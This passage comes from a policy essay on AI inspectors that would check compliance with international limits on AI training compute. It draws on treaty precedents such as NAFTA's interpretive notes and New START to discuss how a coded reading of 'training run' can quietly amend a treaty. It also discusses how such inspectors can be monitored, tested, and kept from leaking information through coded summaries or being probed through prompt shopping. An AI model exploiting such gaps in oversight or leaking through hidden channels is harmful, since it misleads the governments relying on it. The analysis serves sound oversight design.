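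But "binds nobody else" is much less reassuring when the machine is an inspector. When a state's own agent misreads a clause, that state loses an opportunity if the reading is too strict and is exposed to blame if it is too loose. An inspector's reading affects what one government learns about another, so it may determine whether Developer One faces an accusation even if it has no legal force.

*Treaty-Following AI* also accepts that states will probably want agents that lean towards readings in their own state's favour, as government lawyers do. Two countries' agents might then behave differently and so reveal that a clause is unclear, as conflicting verdicts from human inspectors can. An inspector shared by both countries would not reveal unclear clauses in this way.

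Attribution is also riskier for a joint inspector than for an ordinary agent, because the inspector works for two states rather than one. If the law attributed its verdicts to both, a lawyer could argue that each verdict was the parties' common practice. If that argument succeeded, the encoding would in effect set the treaty's terms. It fails because governments must know of a reading and accept it for it to count as their common practice. Attribution makes them responsible for a verdict, but it doesn't show that they shared the reading behind it.

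The article observes that some breaches are much easier to see than others. A state would soon notice if another's agents stopped delivering promised resources, but might take far longer to discover a breach inside the other's internal networks. Most training runs are similarly hidden, so governments would want an inspector but would struggle to check its work.

### Is a report only evidence?

A defender of AI inspectors could reply that the encoding does not amend the agreement, because a report is only evidence. A laboratory that misreads a blood sample does not change the law on drink-driving. Suppose that under the treaty a report opens talks but triggers no automatic penalty. When the inspector reports Developer Two at 11, the developer's government can answer that generating data was never part of a training run. If the other government agrees, the matter ends.

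The defender can add that the inspector's silence does not certify compliance, so a government that learns of Developer One's total from its own spies can still raise it. The parties can also rewrite or dismiss the inspector whenever they agree to, so in the defender's view they remain the lawgivers by Bishop Hoadly's test. Without an inspector, they would have known even less about each other's training.

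This account of the law is correct, provided that the treaty leaves the final decision to the parties. If a report automatically cut off a country's supply of chips, it would be more than evidence, and a wrong report would stand, much like a wrong ruling by a scorer whose decisions are final.

It describes practice much better when the inspector is too strict than when it is too lax. Developer Two's government can reject a report, but the other government cannot reject Developer One's pass, because it does not know there was anything to decide. Its spies might find out, but the two states wanted an inspector because neither could rely on seeing inside the other's laboratories. Rejecting a report is also hard to justify, since the accuser will ask why a government that helped build the inspector began to doubt it only after losing.

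Having no inspector is also the wrong comparison. The governments may have restrained their own developers, or given up demands for other kinds of inspection, because they expected this one to catch what they feared. After ten years of false reassurance, a government may have stopped looking, when it could have stayed cautious had it known it was uninformed.

### Amended in practice but not in law

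An encoding that the parties did not knowingly accept does not change the treaty's legal meaning, but it can still amend the treaty de facto. To decide whether it has, one needs a baseline to compare the encoding with.

An update is compared with the previous version. Switching from adding up all of a model's training to judging each job alone would be a bigger change than the table suggests. A developer could train one model in ten jobs of 9 × 10^25 operations each, for a total of 9 × 10^26, and never trigger a report. The clause would still limit single jobs, but no longer the total training a model could receive.

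The first encoding has no previous version, so it has to be compared with what the parties understood when they signed. If the negotiating record shows that both meant to count all training of one model together, an inspector that counts each job alone weakens their agreement from its first day. If neither had thought about further training, the encoding fills a gap, as the first officer to measure a sea bass had to. If each government had a different count in mind, there was no shared meaning to amend. The inspector then enforces one side's version, and the other side gets less or more than it thought it had signed for.

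A de facto amendment can acquire legal weight once the governments find out about it. Suppose a leak in the sixth year reveals to both governments that the inspector counts each job separately, and each knows that the other has found out. If they keep the inspector running for another five years and neither objects, their silence starts to look like acceptance. A court would probably call the result an interpretation, though the International Law Commission notes that states tend to be more open outside court about having modified a treaty.

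## How can the parties keep control of what their agreement means?

If two governments discover a lax encoding in the sixth year, they can object, but the training it allowed has already happened. They would do better to settle in advance who may change the encoding and how each government will find out about changes. Treaty lawyers have tools for this, and engineers could add others.

### Should code rank as a second text?

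Many treaties exist in several languages, and Article 33 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets rules for interpreting them when the versions conflict. Versions that the parties have adopted as authentic have equal authority, unless the treaty provides that one prevails. The interpreter presumes that these versions mean the same thing. If the usual methods of interpretation don't resolve a difference, the interpreter picks the meaning that best reconciles the versions in light of the treaty's purpose. Any other translation counts as authentic only if the parties agree.

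The parties to an AI agreement could make the encoding authentic in this way. Each government would then have good reason to examine it before signing, and neither could later disown it. It would not matter much that programmers wrote it. Some treaties are authentic in languages that none of the negotiators used, and translators who took no part in the negotiations supplied the nuances.

Even if vague words and exact code have equal authority, an interpreter who reconciles them will usually end up following the code. In *Mavrommatis*, a 1924 case about concessions in Palestine, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that if one of two equally authoritative versions has a wider meaning, a court should adopt the narrower reading that fits both. Code will usually be the narrower version. For example, the words "training run" fit all three ways of counting Developer One's operations,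 but a program that judges each job alone fits only one.

An interpreter could still use the treaty's purpose to resist the program. In *LaGrand* (2001), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether its interim orders bind states. Its statute refers in English to measures that "ought" to be taken and in French to measures that must be taken. The judges relied on the statute's purpose to hold that the orders are binding. A court could likewise refuse to let a developer train one model in ten jobs, each just under the limit, but only if somebody found out and brought a case.

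It is therefore safer for the treaty to provide that its words prevail over the code. As Colorado's benefits errors showed, that rule also needs a deadline for correcting the code. Developers would lose some certainty, since a pass from the inspector would not guarantee that they had complied. The treaty could soften this by barring penalties for conduct the inspector had examined and passed.

The parties can keep much of the code's precision by adding worked examples to the treaty and giving them the same legal rank as the clause. One might read: "A developer that pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and later trains it further with 5 × 10^25 has carried out one run of 12 × 10^25." A minister can understand that example, and a programmer can use it to test the inspector.

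### Three governments explain their own treaty

Examples will not cover everything, so the parties also need a way to answer new questions together. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) gave the power to do this to a commission of the American, Canadian and Mexican trade ministers. The best-known time they used it was during a lawsuit.

NAFTA let foreign investors take a government to arbitration. Under Article 1105, governments had to give those investors' investments treatment "in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment". Pope & Talbot, an Oregon lumber company with a Canadian subsidiary, brought a claim over Canada's export quotas. Canadian officials then began reviewing the subsidiary, made heavy demands for documents and threatened to cut its quota. In April 2001 the arbitrators held that this conduct breached Article 1105, which they read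 as requiring fair treatment in addition to whatever international law required.

The ministers replied on 31 July with the NAFTA Free Trade Commission's *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions* (2001). These stated that Article 1105 requires only the minimum standard in *customary* international law, and that fair treatment adds nothing to it. Custom is one source of international law among several, so adding "customary" narrowed the promise. The ministers said they were clarifying and reaffirming the article's meaning. In a NAFTA Free Trade Commission statement that month, they listed the interpretations separately from some "amendments and technical rectifications". An amendment would have needed approval under each country's domestic procedures.

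Canada had just lost the case and was also one of the three parties that wrote the notes. It sent them to the arbitrators without comment, and later argued that a tribunal could not question anything the commission called an interpretation. *Pope & Talbot Inc. v. Government of Canada* (2002), the award on damages, rejected that argument. The arbitrators held that they had a duty to decide for themselves whether the notes were an interpretation, and they asked for the negotiating history. Canada's lawyers had said in 2000 that they could find none, but in April 2002 Canada produced some 1,500 pages with more than 40 drafts. No draft of the article used "customary" to qualify "international law".

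The arbitrators wrote that if they had to choose, they would call the notes an amendment. They did not have to, because they found Canada's conduct bad enough to breach the article even on Canada's strict reading. They therefore treated the notes as a binding interpretation and still awarded damages of $407,646 plus interest, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA* page.

Their remark about amendment did not decide the case, and the tribunal in *ADF Group v. United States* (2003) gave little weight to the distinction between amending and interpreting. It reasoned that all the parties had spoken, whatever they called their document, and that no source on their intentions could be more authoritative. Endicott makes the same point about two people who agree on what their contract means. The argument is weaker when a joint reading takes something from people who had no part in agreeing to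 it. Pope & Talbot could have lost an award it had already won, and the three legislatures had no say. The Senate's 1988 condition on reinterpreting treaties might also constrain an American President who agreed with Beijing on a new reading of "training run".

The notes took less than four months because all three governments faced investor claims and a narrow reading suited each of them. Two rival states would lack that common interest once the inspector had accused a developer in one of them. They are more likely to agree on a question before either knows whom the answer will hurt. They could also borrow the notes' closing provision, under which interpreting one point does not imply that the parties disagree about others. Without it, a note on fine-tuning might imply that the status of data generation was still open.

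### Technical changes and changes of substance

Some treaties let the parties update details without a full amendment. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties with none against, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. But a change to the annexes that is only "administrative or technical" passes if the convention's Executive Council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the parties decide together, and they can also decide whether the change really is technical. They may not use this route for the rules on challenge inspections, or for definitions that concern only those inspections.

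In 2019 the parties used the easier route to add Novichok nerve agents to the convention's lists of chemicals, after the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, England. The convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so the new entries mainly affected what states had to declare and what inspectors could check. An AI agreement that limits operations has no broader ban behind it, so changing what counts toward the 10^26 limit changes the prohibition itself, even if the change looks technical.

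New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission could agree on changes to the treaty's detailed protocol if they did not affect substantive rights or obligations. Any other change required an amendment. Because both sides had to agree, neither could alter the procedures alone, but neither could make the other resolve a dispute. From 2018, Russia complained that it could not confirm that the United States had converted certain bombers and submarine launch tubes so that they no longer counted toward the limits. The two sides had not settled this when Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

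With an AI inspector, it is easier to tell which updates are substantive, because engineers can run the old and new versions on the same cases. If any verdict changes, the parties can treat the update as substantive, whatever its authors call it. Diplomats would then have to review some harmless corrections, which is acceptable if the cases are well chosen.

### Who could revise the draft AI agreement?

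The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, gives most of the power over definitions to two bodies. The Coalition Technical Body runs the agreement under a Director-General. The Executive Council oversees it and at first consists only of the United States and China, either of which can veto the Technical Body's decisions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member council instead.

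| Change | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent change to a training limit | Director-General alone, for 30 days | Director-General alone, for 30 days |
| Keeping that change for longer | The United States and China must both approve | A majority of the council can approve |
| Amending the articles | The United States and China decide for everyone | All parties must accept, though silence for 90 days counts if the council recommends it |

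In the version by Scher and colleagues, an urgent change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it, while an ordinary change to a technical definition stands unless one of them vetoes it. Ordinary changes are therefore easier to keep, and the veto only works as a safeguard if someone notices what a change does. The draft also lets the Technical Body choose and update the methods for checking how chips are used. An AI inspector would be such a method, so an update to its encoding could also stand unless a country vetoed it.

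For restricted research, a single division of the Technical Body both interprets the categories and modifies them. Scher and colleagues combine these powers because AI may change faster than diplomats can meet. But researchers who ask the division what a category covers may not be able to tell whether they have received an interpretation or a new rule. The two vetoes protect Washington and Beijing, but other parties may only recommend amendments. A state that dislikes the result can leave only by giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling its large groups of AI chips.

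The draft defines "training run" much more carefully than the invented clause does. Its definition includes fine-tuning and has a rule for counting operations in different number formats, but it still leaves boundary cases. The main limit is 10^24 operations, and post-training has a separate limit of 10^23. The draft defines post-training as any training run after a model's pre-training, but the commentary explains that the lower limit is meant for models that existed before the agreement. Suppose a developer pre-trains a new model with 7 × 10^23 operations and fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^23. The total is under the main limit, but the fine-tuning is twice the post-training limit. An inspector would report a breach if it followed the articles, but not if it followed the commentary.

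### Freezing and testing the inspector

The parties can freeze the inspector by agreeing on one version and using hashes to confirm that no other version is running. This prevents the agreement's meaning from changing unnoticed, but it also leaves security flaws unfixed and gives cheaters years to learn what the inspector misses. A compromise is to freeze the prompt, the definitions and the model that gives verdicts, while letting engineers update the parts that read files. This separation is imperfect because a better file reader changes the model's input.

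Agreed test cases make updates safer. By the formula for random checks, testing an update on 300 boundary cases drawn at random from the agreed collection would give a 95% chance of exposing one that changes one verdict in a hundred. This assurance covers only conduct similar to that in the collection. Each government could write part of the collection and keep some cases sealed until the test, so that engineers could not train a new version merely to pass. But each government's cases would hint at its worries or plans.

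Scheduled review catches some of what the tests miss. Scher and colleagues propose a conference every three years and accept that the interval may need to be shorter. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recommends that states begin joint technical testing, in short cycles that they can revise, before they fix their treaty positions. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that negotiators later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He does not think states have that much time with AI.

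A stricter rule would make the encoding expire unless both governments renewed it. A state that gains from a lax reading can usually keep it by refusing to discuss a correction. Under this rule, it would lose both the reading and the inspector. But either state could shut the inspector down by refusing to renew the encoding, much as the United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking appointments.

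### Two encodings and a third verdict

Each state could have its own programmers encode the clause without consulting the other side, whereas Cankaya proposes running one encoding on three machines. The inspector would apply both encodings to every developer. If one encoding counts each job separately and the other adds up all training of one model, Developer One's totals would be 7 and 12, and the conflict would expose the ambiguity. Each state would have some reason to write its encoding honestly, because a harsh one would also catch its own developers.

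Separate teams can still make the same mistake. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. In a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same input over a thousand times, far more often than independent errors would explain. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that an AI system and a checker written as ordinary code may also fail together. They share no training, but they may read the same faulty data, and their makers may have misunderstood the specification in the same way. If both states' programmers assumed that each job was a separate run, Developer One would pass both states' checks.

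Some evidence suggests that different kinds of checker catch different errors. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) tested whether a model still disclosed records after their deletion. A fixed text-matching program cleared 253 of 384 answers. A language model then checked those 253 and flagged 19, and human reviewers confirmed that 15 were disclosures. The program had missed most of these because it did not recognise another form of the same answer. The reviewers also read 19 unflagged answers and found no disclosures, but that sample is too small to rule out errors that both checkers missed. Finding a leaked fact is also easier than deciding what a treaty means.

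An AI inspector needs a third verdict, "unclear", for cases where two encodings disagree or one model is unsure. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a checker for AI agents that can allow an action, block it or ask for clarification, and that gives a clear violation priority over a doubtful one. An inspector could return "unclear" whenever its probability of a breach fell between, say, 20% and 80%. The update that moved the probability from 55% to 45% would then not have affected the outcome, because both versions would have referred the case to the governments.

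Like Prussia's referrals to its law commission, this sends doubts back to the lawmakers. Once both governments have received the question, their silence can begin to count legally as acceptance.

Referral could fail if it is used too often. A wide band would send the governments more questions than they could handle, and a state could describe its projects vaguely to get a ruling of "unclear" instead of "breach". The treaty must also settle what the developer does in the meantime. If it may continue, the training could be over before anyone answers, and Daley points out that detection after a model has been trained and copied gives no warning. If it must stop, a rival can delay a lawful project by prolonging the discussion. Short deadlines would limit the damage from either rule. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows 36 hours to acknowledge concerns about "ambiguous situations" and five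 days to provide clarification.

### What would a boundary-case report reveal?

A third verdict leaks very little information. A check with two possible outcomes reveals at most one bit, and a check with three reveals at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The governments would also need to know what was unclear. If the inspector chose from 16 standard questions, such as whether generating training data counts, each check would have 18 possible outcomes and reveal at most about 4.2 bits.

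Even a few bits of information can be valuable. From the question "Does further training of last year's model count?", a rival learns that somebody has a large project built on last year's model. Leaving out the country's name hides little when there are only two parties, since each government can ask its own developers whether the project is theirs. Daley warns that even a series of bare compliance results may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combines them with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. He wants designers to test what repeated queries reveal, and to let the inspected party check what the inspector collected, kept and disclosed.

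Free text would be riskier. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) warns that explanations can become a second channel for leaks. Its design restricts most fields to fixed categories but keeps a short written summary, which could carry coded information. Standard questions avoid this problem but fail when a case raises a doubt that nobody listed. The inspector could then send only "other" and leave the inspected state to describe the issue.

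The inspected state could also keep a record of everything that leaves the inspector. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that makes an AI service declare each outgoing request before sending it, so that a user can later discover a leak, though not undo it. Testing cannot easily prove that an inspector is safe, either. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) explains that one prompt is enough to show that a model leaks, but a guarantee that it doesn't has to cover every prompt in an agreed range.

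The governments could disguise real questions by mixing them with invented ones. Before the inspector started work, each side would supply hypothetical cases, and the inspector would release some of them along with any real questions. A government that received a question about further training would not know whether such a project existed. Diplomats would spend time on imaginary projects, but their answers would settle points before a real developer raised them.

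### Does a published encoding invite evasion?

If the parties publish the encoding, both governments and the developer can see where it differs from what the parties meant, and the governments can correct it. Secrecy would hide those errors mainly from the people who would want to fix them. Publication also lets a developer see exactly where the limit lies and stop just short of it, but that is compliance if the encoding matches what the parties meant.

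The case for secrecy is stronger for detection methods. A cheater who knows which sites have recording devices, or which power readings raise suspicion, can hide a run that plainly breaks the rule. The parties can therefore publish what counts toward 10^26 while keeping some detection methods secret. Daley suggests a similar division for tests of whether monitoring works, in which a trusted panel protects the sensitive methods and publishes its conclusions with their margins of uncertainty.

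Some openness about enforcement may also help. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a regulator who checks whether AI companies delete data when the law requires it. Keeping the intensity of inspection secret gave the regulator an informational advantage, but announcing it in advance was more cost-effective. The result concerns how intensively a regulator inspects, not how it defines a violation, and a company that fears a fine is a poor guide to how a state that wants a military lead would behave.

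Definitions and detection are harder to separate in a language model, because the same weights do both jobs. To prevent prompt shopping on private copies, the parties could publish the definitions and examples but keep the model in a joint facility that records every query. Each government could still test the model, and the other would see if it asked hundreds of similar questions. But honest testing would also reveal which projects a government was considering.

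### How closely should anyone review the inspector's reading?

An accused government needs somewhere to appeal, such as a joint commission or a panel of arbitrators. The reviewers could interpret the clause themselves, or they could accept any reasonable reading by the inspector. Deferring to the inspector would be quicker, and it would keep national appointees from siding with their own countries in every case. Another reason to defer is that both states chose the inspector.

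The arguments for Chevron deference apply poorly to AI inspectors. A model may be very good at recognising AI training from power data, but voters cannot hold it accountable, and a treaty that provides for its use in finding breaches does not obviously authorise it to define them. Canada's approach is no better suited, because judges there begin with an official's reasons, and a model's stated reasons may not explain its verdict. The *Pope & Talbot* arbitrators decided for themselves whether three governments had really issued an interpretation, and it would be odd to examine a model's interpretations less closely.

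The panel can interpret the treaty afresh while deferring to the inspector's measurements. But a total, such as the inspector's figure of 11 for Developer Two, can hide an interpretation of which components count. The treaty could therefore require the inspector to list the components for the panel: 7 for pre-training, 2 for further training and 2 for data generation. The panel would normally accept those numbers and decide for itself which to add. If the parties had approved a worked example, the panel would have to follow it, because that interpretation came from them.

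Only accused governments appeal, so appeals alone would make the drift towards laxity worse. The panel should therefore also examine a random sample of the boundary cases that the inspector passed. Suppose the inspector passes 200 in a year, ten of them because of a lax reading, and the panel examines 20. The panel would have about a 66% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and about 88% over two such years. Its members would have to look at secret projects that had not triggered a report, so each government would be trusting a few foreign experts with the kind of access it had hoped to avoid by using an AI inspector.
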